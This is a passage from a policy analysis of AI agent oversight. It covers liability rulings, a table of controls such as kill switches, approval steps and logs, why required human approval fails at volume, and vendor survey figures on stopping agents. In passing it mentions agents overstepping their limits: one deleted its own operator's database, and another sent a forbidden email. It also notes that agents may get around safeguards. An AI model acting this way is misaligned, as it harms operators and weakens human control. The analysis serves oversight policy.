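Companies have had little success blaming their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision concerned a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot had only given information. A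 California law based on a similar principle, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether the harm was foreseeable.

These rules mostly protect outsiders and help much less with losses like the one at PocketOS, where the agent damaged its own operator's business. Whether an operator can recover anything from the company behind the agent, the model or the hosting service depends largely on its contracts with them, and standard terms often limit their liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 2026. But it compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so a European car rental firm whose database was deleted couldn't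 rely on it.

### Eight responses and what they cost

Together, the official texts, trading rules and liability law call for eight kinds of response. The costs in the table are inferences from the evidence on each control, because none of the bodies responsible for them has published a measured cost for agents.

| Response | Who asks for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each agent | The Australian Signals Directorate and partners, and NIST's principles, which trace each agent to whoever launched it | Staff time, and the owner may take the blame for actions she had no means of preventing |
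| Narrow, temporary access | NIST, the cyber agencies and Singapore | Someone has to work out what each task needs, and tasks fail if the answer is too narrow |
| Checks during execution | The cyber agencies, for every request, and the AWS and SANS authors | Every route to a system has to pass through the enforcement point, and false alarms stop useful work |
| Approval of irreversible actions | The cyber agencies and Singapore, for high-impact actions or at significant points | The agent waits, and reviewers' attention declines |
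| Spending and rate limits | The cyber agencies, for use of resources; securities regulators, for money | Proper work stops when the total reaches the limit |
| Logs | All four official texts | Storage, plus the risk of collecting sensitive data in one more place |
| Kill switch | The EU AI Act for high-risk systems; the cyber agencies, as interruption during a task | Half-finished work that someone has to sort out, and regular rehearsals |
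| Liability | Contract and compensation law, including the UNCITRAL model where countries adopt it | The operator pays for some errors that only the model's developer could have prevented |

Logs have the widest support, probably because they interfere least with the agent's work, but they also prevent the least. The cyber agencies warn that agents produce very large logs with many repetitive or loosely structured entries, which makes the important ones hard to find.

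Liability is the only response that leaves the choice of controls to the operator. In principle that is an advantage, because an operator who has to pay for leaked records can choose the cheapest effective way to prevent leaks. But liability works badly while operators have no published rates of harm from which to judge the risk, and it can't retrieve a customer's details once they have left the company.

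The law also has a gap in the middle of the table. A company can meet NIST's principles on identity and access, keep excellent logs and name an owner, and still have no rule that stops the complaints agent's forbidden email. Under the cyber agencies' guidance, human approval of data leaving the network might stop it, but that approval is the most contested item on the list.

### Whether required approval protects anyone

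The official bodies disagree less about the principle of human approval than about how much of it people can give. The cyber agencies treat human supervision as essential and want approval before any high-impact action. Guidance from AWS and SANS would send such actions to a person however confident the system is. NIST's staff are warier, and their August post compares the problem to a login attack in which a criminal sends a user repeated confirmation requests until she approves one to make them stop. Even without an attacker, an agent that asks too often trains people to approve requests for the same reason.

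An enforcement point can hold an email until the reviewer answers, so the difficulty is the number of requests rather than the agent's speed. Suppose the complaints agent handles 300 complaints a day and sends one email to a courier for each. The cyber agencies give data leaving the network as an example of something that needs approval, so on a literal reading all 300 emails would need it. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median time was 33 seconds when the screen spelled out the consequences. At that rate, reviewing the emails would take two and three-quarter hours a day. Three such agents would take up more than one person's working day, and nearly all the emails would be harmless.

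Those are poor conditions for careful review. Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven even of the openly dangerous commands they faced. A law that required approval of every outside email would therefore cause a long delay and add little safety. Approval is more useful for a few deletions a week, because the reviewer has time to check which disk the agent has chosen and whether another copy exists.

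Supporters of required approval also argue that it makes somebody accountable. If a named employee approved an email, the company knows whom to ask. NIST answers that habitual approval undermines accountability too. The record shows that the employee clicked "allow" but not whether she understood what she was allowing. The company remains responsible to the customer either way, so the approval mainly changes who inside the company takes the blame. Managers therefore have a reason to keep an approval step even when it rarely blocks an action.

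An operator can test its own approval step by inserting harmless requests that break a rule and counting how many the reviewers refuse, much as Anthropic did. The cyber agencies also recommend regularly assessing whether agents can get around safeguards, including human approval. A legal duty could likewise specify the result that human approval must achieve, instead of requiring a click. Article 14 of the AI Act goes some way towards this by requiring "effective" oversight and awareness of automation bias. How much proof the duty will require is unclear because it doesn't apply yet.

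IMDA's admission about scale supports Hossain and colleagues' proposal that people decide only the cases software can't settle. The cyber agencies' guidance is compatible with this if an operator reads "high impact" narrowly. The guidance leaves the interpretation of that term to the system's designers and operators, who also bear the burden of every extra prompt.

### Whether organisations can list, limit and stop their agents

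Survey evidence on how many organisations have these controls is poor. The only figures on stopping agents come from a 2026 analysis by Kiteworks, which sells data security software. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* relays them, and Zuplo sells tools for managing access to APIs. According to Kiteworks, 63% of organisations can't enforce purpose limits on their agents, 60% can't quickly terminate one that misbehaves, and 55% can't isolate AI systems from the wider network.

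Zuplo does not describe the sample or give the wording of the questions, and it warns readers that these are a vendor's figures. The wording matters because "quickly" might mean a minute or an hour. A respondent might also count an agent as stopped when its program closes, even if jobs it started keep running.

The first figure, 63%, is weak evidence of how many companies have failed to narrow their agents' access, because an operator can narrow an agent's access without being able to limit its purpose. Zuplo nevertheless presents the figure as a measure of least privilege.

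If the same organisations answered all three questions, at least 23% lacked both of the first two controls, and no more than 37% had all three. The 37% figure is self-reported and could be too high, because respondents may be overconfident in their controls, as Knight Capital's compliance department was. It could also be too low, because a security manager may not know about a shutdown procedure that another team maintains.

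None of the Kiteworks figures covers whether organisations can list their agents, but Help Net Security cites broader figures from two sources. It cites McKinsey, a consultancy, for the claim that 80% of organisations have adopted AI and 10% have AI governance. These figures cover AI of every kind, and Help Net Security doesn't explain what counted as governance. In the other source, IBM's 2025 research on data breaches, organisations with a lot of "shadow AI", meaning AI tools used without the organisation's oversight, paid $670,000 more per breach on average. Those organisations may also be larger or have weaker security in general, so the figure doesn't show how much a complete list of agents would save.

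Independent surveys could be more informative if they asked what organisations have done instead of what they can do. For example, they could ask when an organisation last stopped a running agent, how long it took and what carried on afterwards. An organisation that had never tried would have to say so. An organisation's ability to list its agents can also be tested. The cyber agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running. The number of agents running but missing from the register would be more informative than a manager's confidence that the register is complete, and an operator can count them without waiting for a survey.
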